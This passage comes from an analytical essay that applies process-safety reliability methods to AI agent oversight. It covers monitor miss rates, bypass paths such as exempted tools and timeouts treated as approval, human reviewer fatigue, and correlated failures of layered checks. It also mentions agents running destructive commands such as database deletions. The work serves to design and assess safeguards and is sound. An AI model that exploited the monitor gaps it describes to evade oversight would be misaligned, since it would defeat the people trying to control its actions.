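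A layer that escalates decisions to a person can also be incomplete if nobody responds. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, meaning that a person should look. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if someone reviews those actions and stops them all, but 9.8 per cent if nobody reviews them.

### Where a layer begins and ends

Because a layer includes everything from detection to action, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) must account for any part whose failure could stop the layer from working, whether or not that part is on the drawings. This includes a switch that someone forgot to turn back on. Bridges and colleagues call this rule the hardest for new analysts to learn.

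The main example is the relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The pipe beside it often has a hand-operated block valve, which crews close for maintenance. If they forget to reopen it, the relief valve is cut off from the vessel and can't protect it. Several companies compared their records while CCPS was preparing its 2015 guidelines. The relief valves had a probability of failure on demand between 0.001 and 0.02. The probability that a block valve was wrongly closed was between 0.01 and 0.04, even when it was tagged to stay open.

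The layer fails if either valve fails it, so the probabilities add:

PFD of the layer ≈ PFD of the relief valve + probability that the block valve is closed

With the best relief valve and the worst block valve, this gives 0.001 + 0.04 = 0.041, about forty times the figure for the relief valve alone, so buying a better relief valve would barely reduce the total. The guidelines committee decided that analysts must use 0.1 for the whole arrangement until the site proves that a lower figure is justified. The site can do this through an independent audit showing that crews leave the block valve closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time. It can also install something more dependable than a tag, such as position switches that prevent start-up while a block valve is shut.

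The standards for automatic shutdown systems use a narrower calculation, which covers the sensor, the logic and the final valve but not the chance that someone leaves the system in bypass. Dowell thinks this omission makes a large difference. In his experience, very few of the systems rated to fail less than once in a hundred demands can be expected to meet that rating.

A monitor's published miss rate is like the figure for the relief valve alone. Researchers measure it by giving the model every test case and recording every answer. In use, a command also has to reach the monitor, and the verdict has to come back and take effect. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of the destructive commands it reads. Suppose also that 3 per cent of all destructive commands go through a tool that the developer exempted from checking, and that another 1 per cent run because the monitor times out and the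 software lets them through. The layer then misses about 5 per cent, and halving the monitor's errors would reduce that only to about 4.5 per cent.

Routing is the closest equivalent to the block valve. *MAS-Guard*'s eligibility rules skip irrelevant events and trusted cases to reduce model calls, and each exemption is a path around the check. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes only about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger one. As with the two stages of Claude Code's monitor, a harmful exchange gets through if either classifier clears it, so the two form one layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which the first classifier passes on only cases that score between two thresholds.

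The thresholds belong inside the boundary because someone can change them without touching either model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) explains that widening the band of uncertain cases costs more and lowers the miss rate, while narrowing it does the opposite. The effect can be small, as on four of the paper's five datasets, where a combined score for misses and false alarms hardly changed between two settings. Even so, an engineer who narrows the band to save money has modified a protection layer and should have to retest it.

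If the monitor works from a log, any harmful action missing from the log also counts as a miss.

Plant designers long ago made most automatic trips go to the safe state when they lose power, but an alarm needs power to sound. In an outage, an AI monitor behaves like a trip if the agent must wait for its approval, and like an alarm if the agent may proceed without a reply. The monitor may also fail to respond just when an action is risky. When Yang ran 598 risky code snippets past Claude Haiku 4.5, a filter on the provider's platform stopped every response in four batches, so 40 snippets received no verdict. Had the software treated a missing verdict as approval, those 40 snippets, nearly 7 per cent of the total, would have run however well the model judged the rest.

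### One system counted as two

A wide boundary usually raises a layer's PFD, which gives analysts a reason to redraw the boundary. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that split one shutdown system into two on paper. The system has two sensors, one logic unit and two valves. Either sensor can trigger a shutdown and either valve can complete it.

Some invented numbers show what the split achieves. Let each sensor fail with probability 0.01, each valve with 0.02 and the logic unit with 0.005. Treated as one system, it fails if both sensors fail, both valves fail or the logic unit fails:

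0.01² + 0.02² + 0.005 = 0.0055

If the same equipment is counted as two systems, each with one sensor, one valve and "its own" logic unit, each system has a PFD of 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.035, and multiplying the two gives 0.0012. The plant appears more than four times safer, although the equipment hasn't changed. This calculation is wrong because it treats the one logic unit as two that fail independently. Even the single-system figure of 0.0055 is too low, because it leaves out causes that could disable both sensors or both valves.

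This kind of double counting is apparently common. Process Improvement Institute (2026), the consultancy where Bridges and Dowell work, reports in a conference poster that most companies count a plant's ordinary control system too many times and get a "false sense of independence".

A model prompted twice has the same structure: the prompts are like the two sensors, and the model is the logic unit they share. A developer might ask a model first whether a command is destructive and then whether the user requested it, and block the command if either answer is bad. This is a sensible design, and the rule against splitting allows it as long as the developer runs both prompts on the same test cases, counts the cases that get past both, and claims the combined miss rate for a single layer. If each prompt alone misses 10 per cent and the pair misses 8 per cent, the layer's miss rate is 8 per cent,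 not the 1 per cent that multiplying the two rates would give.

### Can a learned component have a PFD?

All of this assumes that a filter or monitor has a PFD to measure. Engineers can assign a PFD to a relief valve because its operating conditions stay much the same from year to year. A filter may face new tools and new kinds of text every month, and some safety engineers doubt that a single probability can describe how likely it is to fail.

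Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the traditional definition still works. In software testing, the PFD is a weighted sum over everything the system might have to deal with:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here x is one possible demand, P(x) is the share of real demands that take that form, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it doesn't. The set of shares is the operational profile. The randomness comes from not knowing which demand will arrive next, so even a program that always gives the same answer to the same demand can have a failure probability. For a model whose answers to the same demand vary, F(x) can be the probability, between 0 and 1, that it fails dangerously on x.

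On this definition, a PFD applies to a system in a particular use. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1 per cent of harmful actions in the patched set and 52.9 per cent in the cloud set. If nine in ten of a company's harmful actions resemble the patched set and one in ten resemble the cloud set, the layer's PFD is about 11 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 48 per cent. The rule layer contains nothing learned, so shifting inputs can be a problem for rules as well as for learned components.

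Zhao also separates tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often failures will occur. Most hard benchmarks are closer to the first kind, because their designers choose difficult cases without regard to how common they are. To estimate a PFD, the developer needs test cases in the same proportions as in real use. If those cases are independent, 29 in a row without a miss support a PFD below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 support one below 0.01. A company whose agents propose a hundred destructive commands a year would need about three years to collect 299 cases, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

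The case against giving AI layers credit rests on that last difficulty. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) points out that engineers routinely estimate failure probabilities for hardware but have no practical way to do so for new software. The main international standard offers a statistical method, but it relies on previous use of the same software "without any single change". *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) adds that a model can perform very differently in use than in testing, and that detecting a shift in its inputs soon enough remains an open problem.

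*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes a middle way, which is to borrow the criteria for safety sensors, whose output also varies with their surroundings. That seems reasonable for a camera in fog, because engineers can describe and measure fog. The equivalent is less clear for a command worded in a new way.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zhao accepts that a change to the model, its prompt, its filters or its routing can invalidate the figure, and proposes a research programme rather than a finished method. The programme is for language-model services. Agents would need further work because their actions change the conditions in which they later act. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can keep a system and its use stable for long enough to measure them.

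A developer can store every harmful action the company has seen and replay them all through a new version of the monitor in an afternoon, which no one can do with a valve and past pressure surges. That makes a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of around 0.1 a realistic claim for a monitor with a fixed version, a known route and a rule that stops the action if the monitor does not respond. Replaying old cases does not help when the cases change. Zhao excludes attackers who adapt to the defences for that reason, since they choose their inputs after studying the layer and no record of past demands gives the odds of the next one.

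## When a human reviewer counts as a separate layer

Process engineers also treat 0.1 as the usual limit for a person. A plant operator who hears an alarm and closes a valve can count as an independent protection layer. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out what the plant has to show first. AI developers often make a person the last check on an agent, so these rules are a good place to start.

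### What a plant must show

The operator must have enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do and finish doing it. The available time runs from when a reading crosses its limit until it is too late to prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues want this period to be longer than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, and longer than five if the operator can do everything in the control room.

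The signal must also be clear and come with written instructions for responding. An operator who has to diagnose a new kind of fault gets no credit in LOPA.

In basic LOPA, even a well-prepared operator gets a PFD no better than 0.1. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) explains that with good training, procedures and rest, the figure should be about 0.05, which analysts normally round up to 0.1. More detailed methods often use 0.01 when the operator has over 40 minutes to respond, but they take more work and expertise.

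Finally, the plant has to test its operators and keep the results. Three companies did this by handing operators a card that described an alarm and timing their responses. In 98 tests covering 12 alarms, every operator responded correctly and in time. But no alarm had more than 12 tests, and 12 successes only support a PFD below about 0.22 with 95 per cent confidence. Pooling all 98 tests lowers that limit to 0.03, but pooling is fair only if the responses are much alike, as the companies believed. The tests also didn't measure the chance that an operator misses the alarm, because each operator was handed the card. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the error rate from drills to allow for the stress of a real event.

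Unlike the plant operator, a person who approves an AI agent's commands has no deadline if the agent waits for an answer. But a permission prompt is a much worse signal than a plant alarm. An alarm should be rare and should mean that something is wrong, while a prompt may appear dozens of times a day and usually means nothing is wrong. The reviewer has to work out from the command whether this prompt is the exception, which is close to the kind of diagnosis that gets no credit as a protection layer in a plant.

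Bridges and colleagues also have a formula for estimating an operator's PFD. It starts from a base error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for working conditions and by a practice factor:

F = (250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²

Here n is the number of times a year that the operator practises or performs the response. If the operator does this once a year, F is about 27 and the PFD is about 0.02. If the task is dull and needs full attention for more than 45 minutes, errors are five times as likely. The PFD then rises to 0.11, which is slightly too high for any credit.

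The second term in the formula makes errors rise again once n passes about 650 repetitions a year. Someone who approves 50 commands every working day, or 12,500 a year, would have a PFD of about 0.05 from repetition alone and 0.25 with the factor for dull work. The formula is for plant alarms, so I would not put much weight on these figures for permission prompts. Still, process engineers seem to expect people to become less reliable when they repeat a task too often.

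### One team, one layer

Bridges and colleagues say an analyst cannot count the same work group, such as an operations shift, more than once in a scenario. Bridges and Clark apply this to the initiating event too. If one member of a group makes the mistake that starts the accident, nobody else in the group, including the supervisor, can count as protection against it, because people who work together soon come to trust each other. Even maintenance and operations staff usually work too closely to count as separate groups.

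A second group can count as a separate layer if it shares no staff with the first, it has an incentive to find and report mistakes, and audits and near-miss reports show that it does its own checking. Analysts also normally make an exception when distance or enough time separates the two actions, or when a missed alarm keeps repeating.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a database, wrongly believing it to be a test copy. The agent asks for approval, and the user, still mistaken, gives it. The user's mistake started the accident, so the user's approval gets no credit. A teammate's approval gets none either. If the agent had chosen the wrong database by itself, the user's approval could count, because the user would not yet have made a mistake.

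ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft the regulator has issued for consultation, calls for companies to assess dependence within a person, between people, and between people and systems. A user who approves their own mistaken instruction shows dependence within a person. Two teammates who share a mistaken belief show dependence between people, and a reviewer who approves a command because the monitor did shows dependence on a system.

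The draft also calls for measures against "unrealistically low single or combined human error probabilities". Three independent reviewers with a PFD of 0.1 each would have a combined PFD of 0.001, a tenth of the PFD of the automatic trip on the tank. An analyst shouldn't assume that figure for three people at neighbouring desks. The principle doesn't set a threshold, so the analyst has to judge how low is too low.

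An older study by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives some idea of how human errors cluster. It examined 37 events in detail and found 270 human errors, with several in every event. Events serious enough to study will contain more errors than an ordinary day. Errors people made earlier, for example in design or maintenance, were four times as common as errors in responding to the event. A reviewer's failure may likewise begin long before the dangerous command appears, when someone chooses the settings or decides what the prompt will show.

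### How people review AI agents

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that reviewers with this bias stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the machine is wrong. Repeated requests for approval also wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, which developers call *approval fatigue*.

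Anthropic reported in its first account of Claude Code's auto mode that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also ran its classifier (the monitor in auto mode) on the same commands.

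The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who misses 86 per cent of dangerous commands would get no credit in LOPA. The testers would have done even worse as a second check after the classifier, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. They would have been expected to catch about 16 if the two checks were independent. Their catch rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

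The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and Anthropic used the results to support making auto mode the default. A developer guarding their own company's database would probably be more careful than the testers, but would have to be far more careful to reach a PFD of 0.1.

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Plans may be easier to judge because they come up less often and show what the agent is trying to do. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

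Many users opt out of reviewing what an agent does. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information to judge the command. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

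*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones. When reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last.

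The agents might have improved, which would justify approving more of their work. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule this out. But they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against this explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

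Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments points to less careful inspection. I find this less convincing, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. The study shows that reviewers behaved differently, but not how many bad changes they approved.

### A reviewer who sees only escalations

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor passes suspicious actions to a human reviewer and lets the rest go ahead. When the monitor misses a harmful action, the reviewer never sees it, just as the operators at Buncefield got no alarm from the stuck gauge.

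This reviewer therefore gets no separate credit. The monitor detects, the reviewer decides, and the two form one layer. Suppose the monitor escalates 90 per cent of harmful actions and the reviewer wrongly approves one in ten of those. The miss rate is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

Multiplying the two error rates as if they were separate layers would give 0.01. The true figure is 0.19, nearly twice what it would be if the monitor blocked everything it flagged. The reviewer is there to release harmless actions that the monitor stopped by mistake. This can be valuable, but it doesn't add protection, and counting every escalation as a catch hides the reviewer's errors.

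Sending more actions to the reviewer can let more harmful ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action is more likely to get through. In the example above, a more sensitive monitor might escalate 98 per cent of harmful actions but also send so many harmless ones that the reviewer approves 30 per cent of the harmful ones they see. The miss rate would then rise from 19 per cent to about 31 per cent.

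If the monitor and the rule layer both escalate to the same reviewer, they may detect danger independently, but both depend on that person to act, like two tank alarms that rely on one operator. The developer can avoid this by letting the rule layer block actions without waiting for the reviewer.

### A reviewer who sees the verdict first

In the second arrangement, the reviewer sees every action along with the monitor's verdict. This is better in one respect, because the reviewer has a chance to catch what the monitor missed, but the monitor will have marked those actions "safe".

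The relevant measure is therefore the reviewer's miss rate on harmful actions that the monitor has wrongly marked safe, not the reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions when working alone, but 60 per cent of those that the monitor has wrongly marked safe. If the monitor also misses 10 per cent, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent that independence would give. Adding the reviewer reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.7, compared with a factor of ten if the two were independent.

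A developer can measure how independent the reviewer is from the monitor by planting harmful commands that the monitor has falsely labeled "safe" and counting how many the reviewer stops. Without such a test, I would count the reviewer and the monitor as one layer. Having reviewers record their own decision before they see the monitor's verdict would also help, although that makes it a blind review.

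### Sagan's objection to extra checkers

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One reason is common-cause failure. The others are that people make less effort when they think someone else will catch what they miss, and take more risks when they feel better protected.

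The loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a single reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, while two reviewers each make less effort but their errors are otherwise independent. If each misses 20 per cent, together they miss 4 per cent, which is still better than one reviewer. If each misses 40 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, which is worse. Two reviewers perform the same as one when each misses about 32 per cent, the square root of 0.1.

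Sagan's third reason also applies to AI agents. A user who knows that a monitor is in place may give the agent wider permissions, which makes the initiating event more frequent or more damaging. A monitor doesn't perform worse just because a person checks after it, but its developer might set a looser threshold for that reason.

Reviewers may slack off less if they don't know what the other checker decided. A company can hide the monitor's verdict, plant known bad commands, and tell each reviewer how many they caught. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, auditing past decisions, and not letting people review work if they benefit from its approval. These measures resemble Bridges and Clark's conditions for a second work group.

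I think this reply is correct but incomplete. Hiding the verdict removes one source of dependence, but reviewers still know that the monitor exists. Hiding the verdict also doesn't make them pay attention. Anthropic's testers were answering ordinary permission prompts, with no classifier to rely on, and they still approved most of the dangerous commands.

### A reviewer who samples without seeing the verdict

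The third arrangement is the most independent. The reviewer looks at a sample of all actions, including those the monitor cleared, and doesn't see its verdict. The difficulty is that a sample misses most things. If the reviewer checks a share s of actions before they run and misses a share h of the harmful ones among them, the layer's PFD is

PFD = 1 − s × (1 − h)

A reviewer who checks a random 5 per cent of actions and misses 10 per cent of the bad ones among them has a PFD of 0.955, which is almost no protection. A reviewer who misses only 5 per cent would have to check about 95 per cent of all actions to reach a PFD of 0.1, and fatigue from that workload would probably raise their miss rate.

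Random sampling still helps measure how often the monitor is wrong, and it can also catch harm that builds up slowly. If an agent repeats the same bad action 100 times, a 5 per cent sample has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one instance, although the reviewer still has to recognise it.

To count as a separate layer against a single command like the PocketOS deletion, the reviewer should see every action of that type and few others. A fixed rule could hold every command that deletes a live database until a person has looked at it, regardless of the monitor's output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar recommendation from Microsoft, which argued in response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should be escalated. But the reviewer isn't independent if the monitor's own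 uncertainty determines which actions are escalated, because the monitor can assign high confidence to a wrong judgment.

The rule that selects commands for human review is part of the human layer, so the developer can't also count it as a separate layer. If the rule fails to recognise 5 per cent of deletions and the reviewer wrongly approves 5 per cent of the rest, the human layer misses nearly 10 per cent of deletions.

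I would give this arrangement a PFD of 0.1 if the reviewer belongs to a different team from the user, can see what the command will affect, follows written criteria for refusing it, and has caught 29 realistic planted commands in a row. A company could feasibly do this for a few dozen such deletions a month, but not for every command its agents run.

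## How shared failures change the arithmetic

If a monitor and a human reviewer each have a PFD of 0.1, their joint PFD is 0.01 if they fail independently and 0.1 if they always fail together. Most real pairs fall between these figures. Engineers usually express a pair's dependence as a correlation coefficient or a beta factor, neither of which identifies its cause. In the 1980s, software engineers worked out why layers with no parts in common still tend to fail together, and their explanation also applies to people and language models.

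### The correlation between two layers

For each harmful action, let M1 be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and define M2 in the same way for the second layer. Averaged over all harmful actions, M1 and M2 give the two miss rates, p1 and p2. The product M1 × M2 is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of M1 and M2 is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

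covariance = P(both miss) − p1 × p2

It is zero if the layers are independent and positive if their misses coincide more often than chance would produce. To get a number that doesn't depend on the scale of the miss rates, statisticians divide the covariance by the standard deviations of M1 and M2. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The result of the division is the correlation coefficient, ρ (the Greek letter rho), and rearranging gives

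P(both miss) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term multiplies the two miss rates as if the layers failed independently, and the second corrects for dependence. If each layer misses 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 0.01 to 0.019, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.055.

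The same correlation between two layers' misses raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. If two independent layers each miss 1 per cent of actions, together they miss one in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 11 in 10,000, which is 11 times the independent rate. If each layer misses only 0.1 per cent, the same correlation makes the joint miss rate about 100 times the independent rate.

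ρ is also easy to misread, because it can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. A pair can't miss more often than its better layer does. If p1 is the smaller rate, P(both miss) is therefore at most p1, and putting that into the formula gives

maximum ρ = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

For the tank, with a PFD of 0.01 for the trip and 0.1 for the alarm, the correlation between their failures can be at most 0.30. That might sound mild, but at 0.30 the trip fails only when the alarm has failed too, so the alarm adds no protection beyond the trip's. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was also low, at 0.09, but because the miss rates were so far apart, at 86 and 11 per cent, it could not have exceeded 0.14. Yang reports each correlation both as a raw figure and as a share of its maximum.

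For a larger panel, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling. If every pair of reviewers has correlation ρ, then n reviewers carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, no panel is worth more than two independent reviewers, whatever its size. But this formula describes how much noise disappears when someone averages the reviewers' verdicts. It does not give the chance that all of them miss the same action, which is what matters for a stack of layers, and for three or more layers the pairwise correlations don't determine that chance.

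### The beta factor

Engineers more often use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with its partners. K. N. Fleming presented the model at a conference in Pittsburgh in the 1970s and later helped write *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) for the US nuclear regulator. Nuclear engineers had good reason to want such a model because, in risk studies of their plants, common-cause failures are the main reason that redundant systems are unavailable.

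Consider several layers with the same PFD, p, and a beta factor of β. One part of each layer's PFD, βp, comes from causes that disable all the layers at once. The remainder, (1 − β)p, comes from causes that affect one layer at a time, so an analyst can multiply it. For n layers,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With a PFD of 0.1 and a beta factor of 0.1, the shared part of each layer's failure probability is 0.01 and the layer's own part is 0.09. Two layers then fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.09², or about 0.018, and three with probability 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011.

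| Number of layers | Joint PFD if independent | Joint PFD with a beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

The second layer still reduces the risk by a factor of 5.5, compared with the factor of ten expected from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. The third reduces it by a factor of only 1.7, and the fourth hardly reduces it at all. Adding similar layers cannot bring the risk below the shared part, βp. With three layers, the risk is already nearly eleven times the product of the individual probabilities.

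A developer can lower the floor by designing the layers to have less in common, and this matters more as the number of layers grows. Reducing the beta factor from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the joint PFD of two layers only from 0.018 to 0.011, but it lowers the joint PFD of three layers from 0.011 to 0.002.

When layers have different PFDs, the shared part can't be larger than the better layer's PFD. In the tank example, suppose a tenth of the trip's failures come from a cause that also disables the alarm. The shared part is then 0.001, which leaves 0.099 for the alarm alone and 0.009 for the trip alone. The joint PFD is 0.001 + 0.099 × 0.009, or about 0.0019. The shared cause disables both layers on only one demand in a thousand, but the tank now overflows about once in 5,300 years instead of once in 10,000.

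The floor is sharp because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer. Later models, such as the alpha-factor model, use separate figures for two components failing together, three failing together and so on. They can describe a cause that disables only some of the layers, but they require records of joint failures, which are rare.

### How checklists set beta

Because joint failures are rare, engineers usually estimate beta by scoring a checklist. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, one such list for programmable electronics, includes questions about whether the signal cables run separately, whether the channels (the parallel sets of equipment) use different technologies, and whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements without communicating. A scoring method converts the answers into a beta factor.

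*Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, lists scores in two columns. The first gives up to 85 points for putting two channels on separate circuit boards and up to 95 for putting them in separate rooms or buildings. For diversity, it gives up to 100 points for pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one and up to 70 for pairing a computer with hard-wired electronics. An assessor may award part of the maximum, so two assessors could reach different betas for the same equipment.

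Engineers can choose from several checklists. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers Humphreys' method and the methods in two international standards. Researchers have also proposed 33 extra questions for the best-known standard's checklist, including some about safety culture, because they thought it left out too much.

An AI developer can't simply fill in one of these checklists, because the standard (IEC, 2010) presents its method as one for "hardware-related common cause failures". A checklist can estimate the effect of putting two circuit boards in one damp room, but it has no calibrated score for two monitors that learned the same error about database commands.

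### A version for AI reviewers

Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt the beta-factor model to AI systems that check other AI systems. They treat each thing that the systems share, such as a base model, a set of tools or a hosting service, as a possible cause of a joint miss. As an illustration with invented numbers, let a shared base model make every reviewer miss 3 per cent of faults and a shared set of tools make every reviewer miss 1 per cent. If the two causes act independently, the chance that at least one of them applies to a given fault is

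1 − 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.04

Ghanem and Al-Bander call this probability γ (gamma). On faults that neither cause affects, each reviewer misses independently with some probability q, and the chance that k reviewers all miss is

γ + (1 − γ) × q^k

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but does not change γ. If every reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults, two independent reviewers both miss 1 per cent. Whenever γ is above 1 per cent, adding one reviewer that shares nothing with the first therefore catches more faults than adding any number that share its base model and tools.

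Ghanem and Al-Bander then work out the floor for each of their four grades of separation, assuming that a single reviewer misses 10 per cent:

| What the systems share | Assumed beta factor | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Model family and version, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.0% |
| Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | 0.70 | 7.0% |
| At most a cloud service | 0.46 | 4.6% |
| No trained component and no data path | 0.05 | 0.5% |

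The floors are only as reliable as the betas, which Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed rather than measured on any agent. They calculated 0.46 from the study of nine judges scoring text. The 0.05 is the top of the range that the international standard expects for diverse programmable electronics, and they applied it to a combination of different vendors' models and a fixed rule engine. The 0.90 and 0.70 are simply assumptions. The model also counts some risk twice if two shared components cause joint misses through the same mechanism.

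The order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages. Still, if the judge data are representative, using models from several vendors leaves a beta factor about ten times the highest value the standard expects for diverse electronics.

### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out a gap in the beta-factor model, which implies that layers with nothing in common are independent. Eckhardt and Lee proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that this is almost never true.

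They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. The share of these programs that would fail on an input x, θ(x), measures how difficult that input is. If two programs are picked at random and their programmers had no contact, each fails independently on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².

In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure probability is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

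P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure probabilities. The variance is positive unless every input that can occur is equally difficult. When it is positive, two programs built in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same formula applies to two oversight layers if a developer builds both in the same way. Let 90 per cent of harmful actions be easy, so that a layer misses 1 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard (destructive commands disguised as routine maintenance, perhaps) and a layer misses 91 per cent of those. Each layer's overall miss rate is

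0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1

and the joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

If the two layers failed independently, together they would miss 1 per cent of actions. Instead, adding the second layer reduces misses only from 10 per cent to 8.3 per cent. The layers' failures have a correlation of 0.81, even though neither layer influences the other. When the first layer misses an action, there is a 91 per cent chance that the action was a hard one, which the second layer will probably miss too.

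Even rare hard cases can have this effect. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which all failures occur on just 1 per cent of demands. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of all demands, so if two programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003 per cent. Because their failures are concentrated on the same 1 per cent of demands, they actually fail together on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times as often.

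A majority vote misses more hard actions than a single layer does, because two layers that miss an action outvote one that catches it. If three of the layers in the 10 per cent example vote this way, they miss 98 per cent of the hard actions, and their overall miss rate is 9.8 per cent, barely better than one layer's. If any one of the three can block an action, the overall miss rate falls to 7.5 per cent.

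### Is there always a floor?

In the same example, ten layers that can each block an action would together miss 3.9 per cent, and fifty would miss about 0.1 per cent. Adding layers keeps lowering the miss rate, but slowly, because each layer has only a 9 per cent chance of catching a hard action. The rate would level off above zero only if some actions get past every possible layer of that kind.

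A developer can't tell from measurements on pairs of reviewers which situation it is in. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models that give the same results for one reviewer and for two. Both models have a miss rate of 10 per cent and a pairwise correlation of about 0.44, which Ghanem and Al-Bander derived from the nine judges. In the shared-cause model, some faults get past every reviewer. In the difficulty model, faults range smoothly from easy to hard, following a beta distribution (a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, unrelated to the beta factor).

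| Number of reviewers | All miss, shared-cause model | All miss, difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The data on pairs are therefore consistent with any floor from zero to 4.6 per cent. A developer who wants to know whether a fourth or fifth monitor is worth adding needs to test at least three together. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, had already used the beta distribution to model programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failures vary from one input to the next.

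### Methods that differ on purpose

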